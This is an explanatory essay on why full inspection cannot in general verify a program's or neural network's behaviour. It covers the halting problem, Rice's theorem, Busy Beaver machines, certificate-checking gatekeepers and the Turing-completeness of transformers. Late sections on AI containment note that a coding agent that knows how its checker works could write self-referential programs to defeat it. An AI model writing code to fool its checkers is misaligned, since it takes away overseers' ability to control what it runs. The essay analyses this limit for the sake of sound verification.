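# Computability limits on verifying a system's behaviour from full inspection of its internals

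## What would it mean to verify behaviour by inspecting a system?

Verifying a system means establishing that it does what someone requires of it. A tester who cannot see inside the system runs it on examples and watches the results. An auditor with full inspection, or white-box access, has the complete code, or every weight of a neural network, and can run the system on any input. Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions an algorithm can answer at all, shows that even with this access and unlimited time, an auditor cannot in general answer every question about a system's behaviour. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to answer questions, shows that many of those an algorithm can answer in principle require too much of either to settle in practice.

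### A program that anyone can read

In May 2016 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *Three announcements* that he, Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear had constructed a Turing machine with 744 states that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Nobody could determine whether this short program would halt.

A Turing machine is the standard minimal model of a computer. A head moves along an endless tape of cells, each holding a symbol, in this case one of two. At every step the machine is in one of a fixed number of states, and a table of rules specifies, for each state and symbol, what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Some rules halt the machine. A machine with 744 states and two symbols has a table of 1,488 entries, which would fill perhaps thirty printed pages. The tape starts blank, so the input is also known.

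The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread, and it looks remote from any table of rules. Arithmetic supplies the link. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out a criterion that Jeffrey Lagarias found in 2002. Write σ(n) for the sum of the divisors of n, and Hₙ for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when

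σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) · log Hₙ

for every whole number n from 1 upwards. The number 12 passes narrowly: its divisors add up to 28, and the right-hand side comes to about 28.32. A machine can apply a test of this kind to 1, 2, 3 and so on, and halt at the first failure. If the hypothesis is true, there is no failure and the machine runs forever.

Others have built the same question into other small programs. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, used 5,372 states a few weeks before the 744-state version appeared. Matiyasevich (2018), in *The Riemann Hypothesis in Computer Science*, used a register machine (a model that stores whole numbers in numbered slots) with 24 registers and 128 instructions. bbchallenge, an online collaboration on small Turing machines, now includes versions with 120 states (September 2026) and 95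 states (October 2026) in its list *Cryptids*.

For ten years nobody knew whether the 744-state machine halts. Running it was little help, because a machine that has not halted after any finite number of steps might still halt later. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The machine halts only if the hypothesis is false, so it runs forever. Its rules had been public and complete throughout, but settling the question took a theorem of number theory that inspecting the rules had not produced.

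The inference from theorem to machine also depends on confirming that those 1,488 rules carry out the arithmetic test as their author intended, which is itself a verification task. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) still described the 744-state count as a claimed improvement.

### Four meanings of "verifying behaviour"

People who want a system verified may want different things. Suppose the system is a program that uses glucose readings to set an insulin pump's dose.

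One request is to predict a single run, such as what dose the controller will set for a patient's readings from last Tuesday. Anyone with full inspection can find out by running the program, provided that it stops. A regulator is more likely to want proof that a property holds for every input, for instance that the dose never exceeds ten units. A hospital planning its staffing may need only an estimate of how often something happens, such as the share of patients who will get an alarm at night. Some error is acceptable in that estimate, but making it requires an assumption about which patients turn up. After an accident, an investigator wants to know why the controller withheld a dose. That requires an explanation, meaning a description that accounts for what the program did at a higher level than its individual steps.

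Success at one of these can bring no progress on another. The clearest case is Antihydra, a Turing machine with six states and so at most twelve rules. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact summary of everything it does on a blank tape. The machine in effect keeps two numbers, which start at 0 and 4. When the second number is even, say 2b, the first goes up by 2 and the second becomes 3b + 2. When the second is odd, say 2b + 1, the first goes down by 1 and the second becomes 3b + 3. If the second is odd and the first is 0, the machine halts instead. The pairs run (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36), and so on.

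This explanation of Antihydra is complete and easy to follow, and any early stretch of the machine's run is easy to predict. There is also a persuasive estimate that it never halts. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, the first number gains half a unit per move on average and drifts ever further from 0, so a halt becomes extremely unlikely. bbchallenge's contributors call such machines "probviously" non-halting, but nobody has proved whether Antihydra halts.

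### Specifications, checkers and certificates

A *specification* is a precise statement of the required behaviour, such as "for all readings between 1 and 30, the dose is at most ten units". A *counterexample* is an input on which the system violates the specification, such as a reading of 17.2 at which the pump delivers twelve units.

The specification above describes a *semantic property*, one that depends on what the program does. "The code contains a line that caps the dose at ten" is a *syntactic property*, one that depends only on the program's text. Syntactic properties are easy to check by reading, but they are weak evidence of what the program does, since the line may be in a branch that the program never reaches.

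A checker takes a system and a specification and gives a verdict. It is *sound* if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and *complete* if it settles every case. Neither property is enough on its own, since a checker that always answers "don't know" is sound and one that approves everything is complete. A *certificate* is evidence that a checker can test mechanically. For example, the reading of 17.2 certifies a violation because anyone can feed it to the controller and look at the dose.

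The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also a certificate, though a much larger one, and its reception shows how much these definitions matter in practice. The communities behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the result on four grounds in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after Alpöge's release. Experts had vetted the library's formal statement of the hypothesis, which serves as the specification. Dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the vetted statement, which rules out a valid proof of a different statement. Finally, several proof checkers accepted the exported proof.

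That last ground depends on the checkers being sound, and in 2026 there was reason to worry. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that a spate of bugs came to light in Lean's kernel, the small component that makes the final check on every proof, and in rival checkers. Breitner responded by writing a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The guarantee is relative to set theory, so it still requires trust, but in a smaller and much older set of assumptions.

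### Decidable, semi-decidable and expensive

In computability theory, a "problem" is a set of questions, one for each input. A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm always stops with the right answer. "Is this whole number prime?" is decidable because an algorithm can check whether any smaller number greater than 1 divides it.

A problem is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm confirms every true case but may run forever on false ones. The standard example is whether a program halts on a given input, since running the program will confirm that it halts if it does. As *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings* (2026) recounts, Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no algorithm can decide this for every program and input. Rice's theorem extends the result to every semantic property that some programs have and others lack. Whether a program never halts is not even semi-decidable. If it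 were, one could run both confirming procedures side by side until one finished, and so decide halting. An auditor who ran the 744-state machine with unlimited time and tape would eventually find out if the Riemann hypothesis were false, but could never confirm that it was true by running the machine.

Decidable problems differ in how much computation they require and how fast that amount grows with the size n of the input. Theorists mainly distinguish polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, from faster growth. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about forty trillion years. The classes below sort problems by such measures. "Short" means of polynomial length and "quickly" means in polynomial time.

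| Class | What puts a problem in it | An everyday problem |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm answers it quickly | Does any road route join these two towns? |
| NP | Every yes answer has a short certificate that a checker can test quickly | Can a school fit its exams into ten slots with no pupil in two at once? The certificate is a timetable. |
| coNP | Every no answer has such a certificate | Does every combination of switches on this panel leave the siren silent? The certificate for "no" is one combination that sounds it. |
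| Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | It asks whether some choice works against every reply, or whether every choice has a reply, with a quick test at the end | Can an installer fix some of the switches so that no setting of the others sounds the siren? |
| #P | It asks how many certificates there are | How many combinations sound the siren? |
| PSPACE | An algorithm answers it in a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the player to move force a win at Reversi, on a board of any size? |
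| NEXPTIME | Every yes answer has a certificate that may be exponentially long, and testing it may take exponential time | Can copies of these patterned tiles cover a square floor, edges matching, when the side is a number of thirty digits? |

The exam problem is also *NP-complete*, which means it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A fast algorithm for it would therefore give a fast algorithm for all of them. Searching for a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete too.

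For a system that always finishes quickly, such as a fixed network, the four meanings of verification correspond to different complexity classes. Predicting one run is in P. Checking that a property holds for every input has the form of a coNP problem, because a single counterexample refutes it. Computing an exact frequency requires counting, which suggests #P. Asking whether there is a short description that agrees with the system on every input has the form of a problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because it asks whether something exists that meets a condition for every input.

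Each class of yes-or-no questions in the table contains P and lies within NEXPTIME, and PSPACE contains all the others except NEXPTIME. #P consists of counting problems, which can be solved with polynomial memory, and the power to solve them is enough to settle every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. Theorists have proved that NEXPTIME is strictly larger than both P and NP, and that some problems are undecidable however much time and memory an algorithm may use. Most of the other separations are unproven. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, that NP differs from coNP, or even that P differs from PSPACE. If P equalled NP, coNP and the second level of the polynomial hierarchy would also equal P. The undecidability of halting is therefore a theorem, but the claim that no quick algorithm can solve a given NP-complete problem is a conjecture, which nearly everyone in the field accepts.

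### What an auditor sees in a neural network

A neural network's parameters are numbers, mostly weights. Each unit in a ReLU network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and a number called a bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −3 and bias 1 turns the inputs 4 and 2 into 8 − 6 + 1 = 3. It turns 1 and 2 into 0, because the total is −3. The outputs of one layer of units become inputs to another. Together, the parameters and the connections between units determine the network's output on every input, as completely as source code determines a program's.

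A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets a neural network's weights, adjusting them in many small steps that each reduce the error on a batch of examples. Source code comes with names, comments and a division into functions, which describe what its author meant each part to do. Comments can be wrong, but they still give an auditor a claim to test for each part, and often a way to test the parts separately. A weight of −0.0317 comes with no such claim, and its contribution depends on the other weights. Different sets of weights can also produce identical behaviour. For example, doubling the bias and all the weights leading into one ReLU unit, then halving the weights leading out of it, leaves every output of the network unchanged.

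Size makes this worse, since reading a billion weights at one per second would take more than thirty years. But I don't think size and missing comments are the only causes of the difficulty. Yedidia and Aaronson wrote their Riemann program in a language much like Python, which their software translated into Turing-machine rules. Its purpose was public and its source was readable, yet for a decade no one knew what it would do.

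### One system or all systems

Turing's theorem rules out a single method that can determine, for every program, whether it halts, but it leaves open what we can find out about a particular program. For any one machine, an algorithm that gives the right answer trivially exists. It is either the program that prints "halts" or the program that prints "never halts", and the difficulty is knowing which. Aaronson made a similar point in 2016 when he remarked that once someone proved the Riemann hypothesis, a one-state machine that loops forever would "encode" it.

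Busy Beaver numbers show how far Turing's limit on deciding halting extends. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state, two-symbol machine can take from a blank tape before halting. Anyone who knew BB(n) could decide whether such a machine halts by running it for that many steps, because a machine still running after that will never halt. An algorithm that computed BB(n) for every n would therefore contradict Turing's theorem. Individual values can still be proved, however, and the bbchallenge collaboration has proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870, which settles whether each five-state machine halts. Dos Santos and colleagues counted 1,094 six-state machines still unresolved in August 2026, including Antihydra. Turing's theorem does not imply that any of them will remain unresolved.

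Some limits do apply to a single machine. Yedidia and Aaronson built one with 7,910 states that ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, cannot prove runs forever, assuming that a somewhat stronger set theory is consistent. The proof becomes possible if the consistency of that stronger theory is added to ZFC as an axiom, so the limit depends on which axioms are used. bbchallenge now lists a machine with 215 states that halts only if ZFC is inconsistent.

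Complexity results need the same care. NP-completeness describes how hard the worst cases in a whole family of problems become as inputs grow. A checker may still determine in seconds whether a particular network meets its specification.

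## Why can no general method decide what an arbitrary program will do?

Turing's theorem covers every program in a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any computation given unlimited time and memory. Python, C and the rule tables of Turing machines are all Turing-complete. The proof is short, and the later results about messages, harm and trust are proved using the same main idea.

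### The halting problem

Suppose there is a checker called HALTS that takes the text of a program p and an input x, always stops, and correctly reports whether p halts on x. It may read all of p, run it, or do anything else an algorithm can do.

A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as input to another program, or to itself, much as a word counter can count the words in its own source code. HALTS is also a program, so a programmer can use it as a component. The programmer writes CONTRARY, which takes the text of a program p and follows three instructions:

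1. Run HALTS on p, with p's own text as the input.
2. If the answer is "halts", loop forever.
3. If the answer is "never halts", stop.

When CONTRARY runs on its own text, the answer HALTS gives in step 1 is a prediction about that same run. If the answer is "halts", CONTRARY loops forever, and if the answer is "never halts", CONTRARY stops. Either answer is wrong, which contradicts the assumption that HALTS is always right, so no such checker exists.

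The argument also shows how to build a program that defeats any particular checker. Suppose a checker simulates p for a million steps and answers "never halts" if p is still running. The version of CONTRARY that contains this checker will wait for that answer and then halt. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, tested eight checkers against programs designed to do the opposite of whatever the checker predicted. The checkers only had to predict whether a program would perform a forbidden operation within a fixed number of steps, from 8 to 1,024. The checker that simulated every step was always right. The seven faster ones, including one that simulated half the steps and one that searched the program's text for the forbidden instruction, were always wrong.

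A checker that is never wrong but sometimes runs forever gives no answer about CONTRARY, because either answer would be wrong. CONTRARY therefore stays at step 1 forever. Anyone who knows that the checker is never wrong can work out that CONTRARY never halts, although the checker will never output that answer.

### From halting to other behaviour

Auditors usually care about something other than halting. Say that the controller of a chemical plant must never send the message "open valve 3", and suppose a checker called SENDS could decide, for every program, whether it ever sends that message. Given any program p and input x, a programmer can write a new program t with two instructions:

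1. Run p on x, discarding any messages that p tries to send.
2. Send "open valve 3".

Program t reaches the second instruction exactly when p halts on x. Applying SENDS to t would therefore determine whether p halts on x, for any p and x. Turing's theorem rules that out, so SENDS cannot exist. Computer scientists call this argument a reduction because it converts every halting question into a question about messages that has the same answer. Writing t does not require running it, so the argument holds even if p never halts. Program t must discard p's own messages because p might otherwise send the forbidden one before halting or looping.

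Anyone who reads t will see the line that sends the message, but they cannot tell in general whether the program ever reaches that line.

Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result, in a 1951 dissertation, that no algorithm can decide a semantic property that some programs have and others lack. The proof changes only the last instruction of t. Suppose an idle program, which runs forever and does nothing visible, has the property, as it does with "never sends the message". Let b be any program that lacks the property, and let t run p on x with no visible effect and then behave exactly like b. If p halts on x, t behaves like b and lacks the property; if p runs forever, t behaves like the idle program and has it. A checker for the property would again decide halting. If the idle program lacks the property, the same argument works with a b that has it.

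Rice's theorem applies only to properties that two programs with the same visible behaviour must either both have or both lack. "Contains no instruction for sending messages" is a syntactic property, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also does not cover "sends the message within a thousand steps", which depends on the program's speed as well as on what it does. A checker can decide that property by running the program for a thousand steps. Either property might do as a substitute for the one that the plant's owner wanted.

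### Why violations are easier to confirm than compliance

Rice's theorem shows that neither "sends the message" nor "never sends the message" is decidable. The Rice–Shapiro theorem distinguishes between them. It was originally stated for programs that take and return whole numbers. A semantic property is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every program that has it, and only those programs. The theorem says that a program has such a property exactly when some finite part of its table of inputs and outputs guarantees it, meaning that every program whose table contains those entries also has the property.

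"Returns 7 on some input" passes this test, because a single entry with output 7 guarantees it. "Never returns 7" fails, because any finite list of entries without a 7 also fits a program that returns 7 on the next input. No algorithm can therefore confirm this second property for every program that has it. The same reasoning applies to messages. A log that contains "open valve 3" proves a violation whatever the program does afterwards, but a log of a million silent steps does not rule out a violation at the next step.

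The theorem implies that if a semantic property is semi-decidable, an algorithm can list the finite records of behaviour that guarantee it. A tester who could not read the code, but could run the program for as long as necessary and compare the results with that list, would also eventually confirm every true case, so for this purpose reading the code adds nothing to running it. Reading the code can still help prove something about one particular program, because that does not require a method that works on all programs.

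Pérez-Acle extends the one-sided pattern to a setting where an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has separate rulebooks for allowing and refusing programs, and must support each verdict with a machine-checkable certificate. The results differ across three requirements.

| Requirement | Can a rulebook certify every violation? | Can a rulebook certify every compliant program? |
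|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret inputs the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Observation cannot always confirm that a program keeps a secret or that it leaks one. A leak is plain if the two reports differ at some point, but a leak can also occur when one report stops while the other goes on, and an observer cannot distinguish a report that has ended from one that is slow. Observation also cannot confirm that a program will answer every request, since it may answer a thousand and ignore the next, or that it has failed to answer one, since a late answer may still arrive.

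The ingredients of these proofs are decades old, as Pérez-Acle acknowledges. A less familiar result is that any sound rulebook for certifying safe programs fails to certify some safe program that is only slightly longer than the code that checks its certificates. This program searches for a certificate that the rulebook would accept for the program itself, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound rulebook cannot accept such a certificate, because the program would then find it and perform the forbidden operation. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe. Adding a special rule to certify it produces a longer rulebook, which fails to certify a different safe program.

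### Machines that the standard axioms cannot settle

Looking for a mathematical proof instead of an algorithm does not get an auditor around this limit, because checking a proof is mechanical. A program can go through every possible text in order of length and pick out the valid proofs from a given set of axioms. Suppose ZFC, the standard axioms, could prove "this machine never halts" whenever that was true. Running the machine alongside a search for such a proof would then decide halting in every case.

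That argument works only if ZFC never proves "never halts" about a machine that does halt, and consistency is enough to guarantee this. If a machine halts, the record of its steps amounts to a proof that it does, so if ZFC also proved that the machine never halts, it would contradict itself. So if ZFC is consistent, some machines run forever although ZFC cannot prove that they do. This is a form of the incompleteness theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It applies to any consistent set of axioms that an algorithm can list and that is strong enough to describe the steps of a machine.

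*The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009), a survey, describes a machine M that lists the theorems of ZFC and halts if it finds the statement that M never halts. If M halted, ZFC would have proved something false about a halting machine, which a consistent ZFC cannot do. So M never halts, and ZFC never proves that it doesn't. The only premise this argument adds to ZFC is that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC cannot prove unless it is inconsistent.

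Such machines are easy to describe but hard to make small. Yedidia and Aaronson note that the most direct design, which searches for a contradiction in ZFC, would need a huge number of states to handle the rules of logic. They used a statement about graphs instead and reached 7,910 states. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) cites a later machine with 748 states, and others with 636 and 432 that had not yet been verified. In an October post, the mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) drew attention to a 230-state machine that works with a much simpler theory, which is consistent exactly when ZFC is. The 215-state machine on bbchallenge's list has only 430 entries in its rule table. Aaronson has conjectured that ZFC does not settle the value of BB(20).

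### How small the unsettled machines are

The Busy Beaver project shows how much researchers can prove when they study machines one at a time. There are about 16.7 trillion rule tables for five-state machines, but many differ only in the names of the states or in rules that the machine never reaches. Blanchard and colleagues removed these duplicates, leaving 181,385,789 machines. They then ran the remaining machines through a series of "deciders", programs that return "halts", "never halts" or "unknown".

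Nearly all the deciders use the same idea. They search for a set of configurations (a state, a head position and the contents of the tape) that includes the starting one, contains no halting one, and has no step leading out of it. Finding such a set proves that the machine never halts, without simulating its whole run. The deciders left thirteen machines unresolved, and people wrote a separate proof for each. One of the thirteen settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The proof for another takes almost 7,000 lines in Coq, a proof checker comparable to Lean. The proof of the five-state value appeared in 2024, although Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it.

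With six states, about 33 billion machines remain after the same kind of pruning. On October 30, 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 1,303 of them as unsettled, or 608 if equivalent machines count once; an informal count stood at 998. Simulation cannot settle them all, because a machine may run for too long before it halts. The current six-state record holder halts only after more steps than a tower of exponents, 10 to the 10 to the 10 and so on. The height of that tower is itself a tower of tens, and the height of this second tower is a tower of eight tens. Blanchard and colleagues, deliberately echoing Brady, predict that nobody will ever prove the six-state value.

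A small machine can encode Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, just as one can encode the Riemann hypothesis. One such machine, with 25 states, halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Pérez-Acle turns the same search into a safety question with a program that tests the even numbers in order and performs a forbidden operation at the first counterexample. The program passed every test of up to a million steps, and a certificate that it is safe would also prove the conjecture.

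### Applications to AI

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the reduction to an AI far more intelligent than people. They model the AI as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world through its output. They define containment as having a control strategy that stops R from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans and otherwise allows it to act. This requires a function Harm(R, D), which is true when running R on D harms humans.

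The proof that no algorithm computes Harm uses a program called HaltHarm. HaltHarm runs a Turing machine T on an input I and then calls a routine that harms humans. T has no access to the outside world, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I. This is the valve argument with harm in place of the message. The theorem is correct, and it covers all programs and inputs taken together.

Their conclusion about superintelligence depends on a further inference that is invalid. They assume that R can simulate every Turing machine and that its programming language includes an operation that harms humans, and they infer that no algorithm can compute how to contain it. But an interpreter that runs any program it receives, blocks every external action, and prints nothing can also simulate every Turing machine, and its language may include an instruction that opens valves. This interpreter never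 opens a valve, and a short proof from its code would establish that.

The conclusion would hold for an R that made harmful acts depend on the outcome of arbitrary computations, such as a machine that ran any code strangers gave it and let that code access the valves. No algorithm could decide for every input whether that machine would do harm, even though it is a single fixed program. Undecidability can therefore affect one system, provided that the question covers infinitely many inputs.

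Alfonseca and colleagues also set a very demanding standard for containment, under which a strategy fails if it sometimes blocks a harmless action, even if it never allows a harmful one. Their proof treats harm as a ready-made routine, but a real auditor would have to specify which physical events count as harm before any theorem about programs applied. They also claim that predicting harm requires simulating R. This does not follow, because Busy Beaver deciders can prove that a machine will never do something, and they don't need to simulate it to the end. In 2016 they cited about forty unresolved five-state machines as a sign of how hard inspection is, and judged that a superintelligence would be even harder to inspect. All of those machines have since been resolved by proof, but the general problem remains undecidable.

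*On Controllability of AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, argues more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and gives unverifiability as one of the reasons. A verifier is itself a program or a person that may be wrong, so verifying it requires another verifier, and so on. This regress is a reason to doubt absolute certainty, which is a separate issue from undecidability. In practice, the regress can end in something small. To accept the five-state result, for example, a sceptic needs to trust Coq and read a 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions.

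Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, study an AI system that may decline to answer, which makes their theorem harder to escape. It depends on three definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if, on every instance of a task, it either answers correctly or abstains. If it uses randomness, any answer that it gives with non-zero probability must be correct.
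- A set of people H *trusts* a system if every person in H assumes that the system is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve, with non-zero probability, every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

An accurate system never approves a bad program and never rejects a good one. Trust is only an assumption, which may rest on a proof, on testing or on nothing, and may be mistaken.

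The theorem states that an accurate system that some people trust cannot have human-level reasoning. In the simplest version, an AI system A must determine whether a program stops on every input, and it always gives a verdict or abstains within a finite time. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own text. If A outputs "stops on every input", G loops forever; otherwise G returns 0. That verdict would be wrong, so an accurate A never gives it, and G therefore returns 0 and stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that G stops on every input, but A can never output that conclusion.

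Panigrahy and Sharan prove the same for other semantic properties, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that A always stops and never enters such a state itself. In a probabilistic version, A's estimates must be within 0.25 of the truth, and A still always abstains on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

The theorem is valid, but I think the phrase "human-level reasoning" overstates it. The human proof about G assumes that A is accurate, which the people in H may be unable to prove. The trick also works on a person. If G waited for a mathematician's verdict on whether G stops and then did the opposite, the mathematician could not correctly announce that G stops, but a colleague who trusted the mathematician could. A second AI system that assumed A's accuracy could also settle G. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that extending A in this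 way solves that instance, but reply that the extended system faces a new G of its own. They also say explicitly that they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior. By their definition, a system that had proved the Riemann hypothesis would still fall short of human level if it had to abstain on G.

### What the theorems leave open

Critics of these applications point out that although every checker fails on some program, it does not follow that some program makes every checker fail. CONTRARY makes the checker it contains fail, but a different checker may handle it easily. It will be hard to determine whether a plant controller can ever open a valve if the controller's behaviour depends on something like Goldbach's conjecture, but few engineers would deliberately design one that way.

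Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, each 4 to 24 instructions long, and found that about 1.6% performed the forbidden operation. Running each program for only 8 steps missed 30% of the violations among the longest programs. Running them for 64 steps missed two violating programs in the whole sample, and 128 steps missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical". As Pérez-Acle concedes, random programs are a poor guide to software that people or AI models write, so these figures show only that a problem can be undecidable in general and still be easy in nearly every case.

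The theorems rule out a checker that is both sound and complete for all programs, but letting the checker answer "unknown" gives up completeness and removes the contradiction. Compilers for typed languages have worked this way for decades. They reject some programs that would have run without error, and programmers rewrite them. If the checker is sound, a gatekeeper who refuses every program marked "unknown" will never admit an unsafe one. The gatekeeper will also refuse infinitely many safe programs, but the theorems do not show that anybody needs them. When Pérez-Acle went through all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, sound methods certified 98.2% of them as safe.

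The remaining option is to restrict the class of programs, which Alfonseca and colleagues reject. They write that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligent machine would use a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input, and they think that restricting the machine would make it useless for problems such as epidemics and climate change. But a language that can express any computation can also express simple ones, and a designer can decide which programs to accept. For example, an AI system might use any amount of unrestricted computation to design a train timetable but be required to deliver it in a format that a checker can verify completely.

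Their objection is stronger for an AI agent that writes and runs arbitrary code. Pérez-Acle's results apply when the agent's language can express every computation, running time is unlimited, the rule concerns behaviour, and every verdict needs a checkable certificate. Some coding agents come close to meeting these conditions. An agent that knew how its checker worked could also write programs to defeat it, and Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that self-referential programs may not be far-fetched once systems have general abilities. But if the checker is sound, such a program can at most get the verdict "unknown", and the gatekeeper can still refuse it.

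## Does undecidability apply to neural networks on finite hardware?

Turing's theorem concerns machines with an endless tape, which nobody can build. A computer with b bits of memory has at most 2^b states. If it runs without outside input, it must either halt within 2^b steps or return to an earlier state and repeat the same steps forever. An algorithm can therefore decide whether it halts by running two copies of the machine, one at twice the speed of the other, until one halts or both are in the same state again. This method doesn't require storing every state along the way. With outside input, a repeated state no longer proves a loop, because the next input may differ, but an auditor can still search the finitely many states that the machine can reach.

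This objection is correct for every neural network on a real computer with a fixed amount of memory, but it has little practical value because there are too many states to check. Three hundred bits, enough for a short line of text, allow 2^300 or about 10^90 states. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10^64 years. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the number of tokens it can use at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000, there are 10^500,000 possible full-length inputs. If the model always picks its most likely next token and keeps nothing outside the window, its output must eventually halt or start repeating, but this is guaranteed only after some 10^500,000 tokens.

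These numbers are for exhaustive search, which a proof can sometimes avoid. For example, a 300-bit counter that starts at zero, adds one at every step and halts when every bit is 1 runs for about 10^90 steps, but it is easy to prove that it halts. No such shortcut is known for the general case. Deciding whether a program halts within a given amount of memory is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Halting is therefore decidable when memory is finite, but no known method is practical in the worst cases.

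### What makes a network Turing-complete

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a fixed-length list of numbers from each item to the next. In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that such a network can simulate any Turing machine if its numbers have unlimited precision.

The proof stores a stack of symbols in one number x between 0 and 1. Written in base 4, x has a digit 1 for each symbol 0 and a digit 3 for each symbol 1, with the top of the stack first. To add a symbol 1, the network replaces x with x/4 + 3/4, and to remove it, the network computes 4x − 3. The top symbol is 1 if x is at least 3/4, and 0 if x is below 1/2. The gap between those ranges lets a simple unit distinguish them. Two stacks represent a tape, one for the cells to the left of the head and one for the rest.

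Each symbol takes two binary digits, so a million tape cells need about two million bits of precision. Practical networks use 32 bits per number or fewer. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) points out that a recurrent network with D numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton, a machine with no memory beyond its current state, and has at most 2^(kD) states.

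Most of today's language models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different positions in a text and output a token after a fixed number of layers. To compute for longer, a transformer appends the token to the text and reads the text again, using it as scratch space. Proofs that transformers are Turing-complete rely on scratch space that can grow without limit, and most also rely on numerical precision that can grow.

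People often omit these conditions when they cite the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the transformer architecture is Turing-complete and infers that nothing fundamental prevents it from managing state correctly. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) gives a more careful account, in which a transformer's abilities depend on its depth, width, precision, positional encoding (the numbers that represent each token's position) and input length.

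Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, separate two claims that the literature tends to merge: that a single fixed system can carry out a given computation on inputs of every length, and that for each length there is some model, larger or more precise than the last, that can do it. They argue that only a proof of the first claim establishes Turing-completeness, and that most published proofs are of the second. The distinction matters to an auditor, who inspects one set of weights rather than an endless series of them.

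Several recent results keep the precision constant or nearly so:

- Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, fix both the number of parameters and their precision. Their transformer uses its window as a queue, in which the oldest token drops out as a new one joins, and a machine with a queue can simulate a tape by cycling through it. The window must be as long as the memory that the simulated machine needs. They prove that windows of length proportional to s(n) solve exactly the problems that Turing machines solve with memory proportional to s(n), where n is the input length and s(n) is at least n.
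- Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use the smooth attention weights and rounding of real models. Their transformers simulate a Turing machine up to a chosen time limit, with depth and width that grow as the logarithm of that limit. A common 16-bit number format suffices for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens.
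- Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that one fixed transformer of finite precision is not Turing-complete, even with unlimited scratch text. It cannot even evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, because its positional encoding eventually repeats and its smallest attention weights round to zero.

Li and Wang's result is compatible with that of Qiao and colleagues because Li and Wang adjust the positional encoding every time they lengthen the window, whereas Qiao and colleagues hold it fixed. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) obtain a single transformer with smooth attention that simulates Turing machines, but, as Brösamle and Eckstein note, its precision must grow in proportion to the simulated running time, and the simulation takes exponentially many steps. In all the positive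 results, something that is fixed in a deployed model grows without limit.

### Is there any input that the model accepts?

Questions about a network that always stops after one pass can still be undecidable if its input can be of any length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that read a whole input and then accept or reject it. It examines whether an algorithm can tell, from the complete transformer, whether it accepts at least one input. Many audits amount to answering this question. For example, someone checking a spam filter might want to know whether any message that contains all of a given set of suspicious words still gets through.

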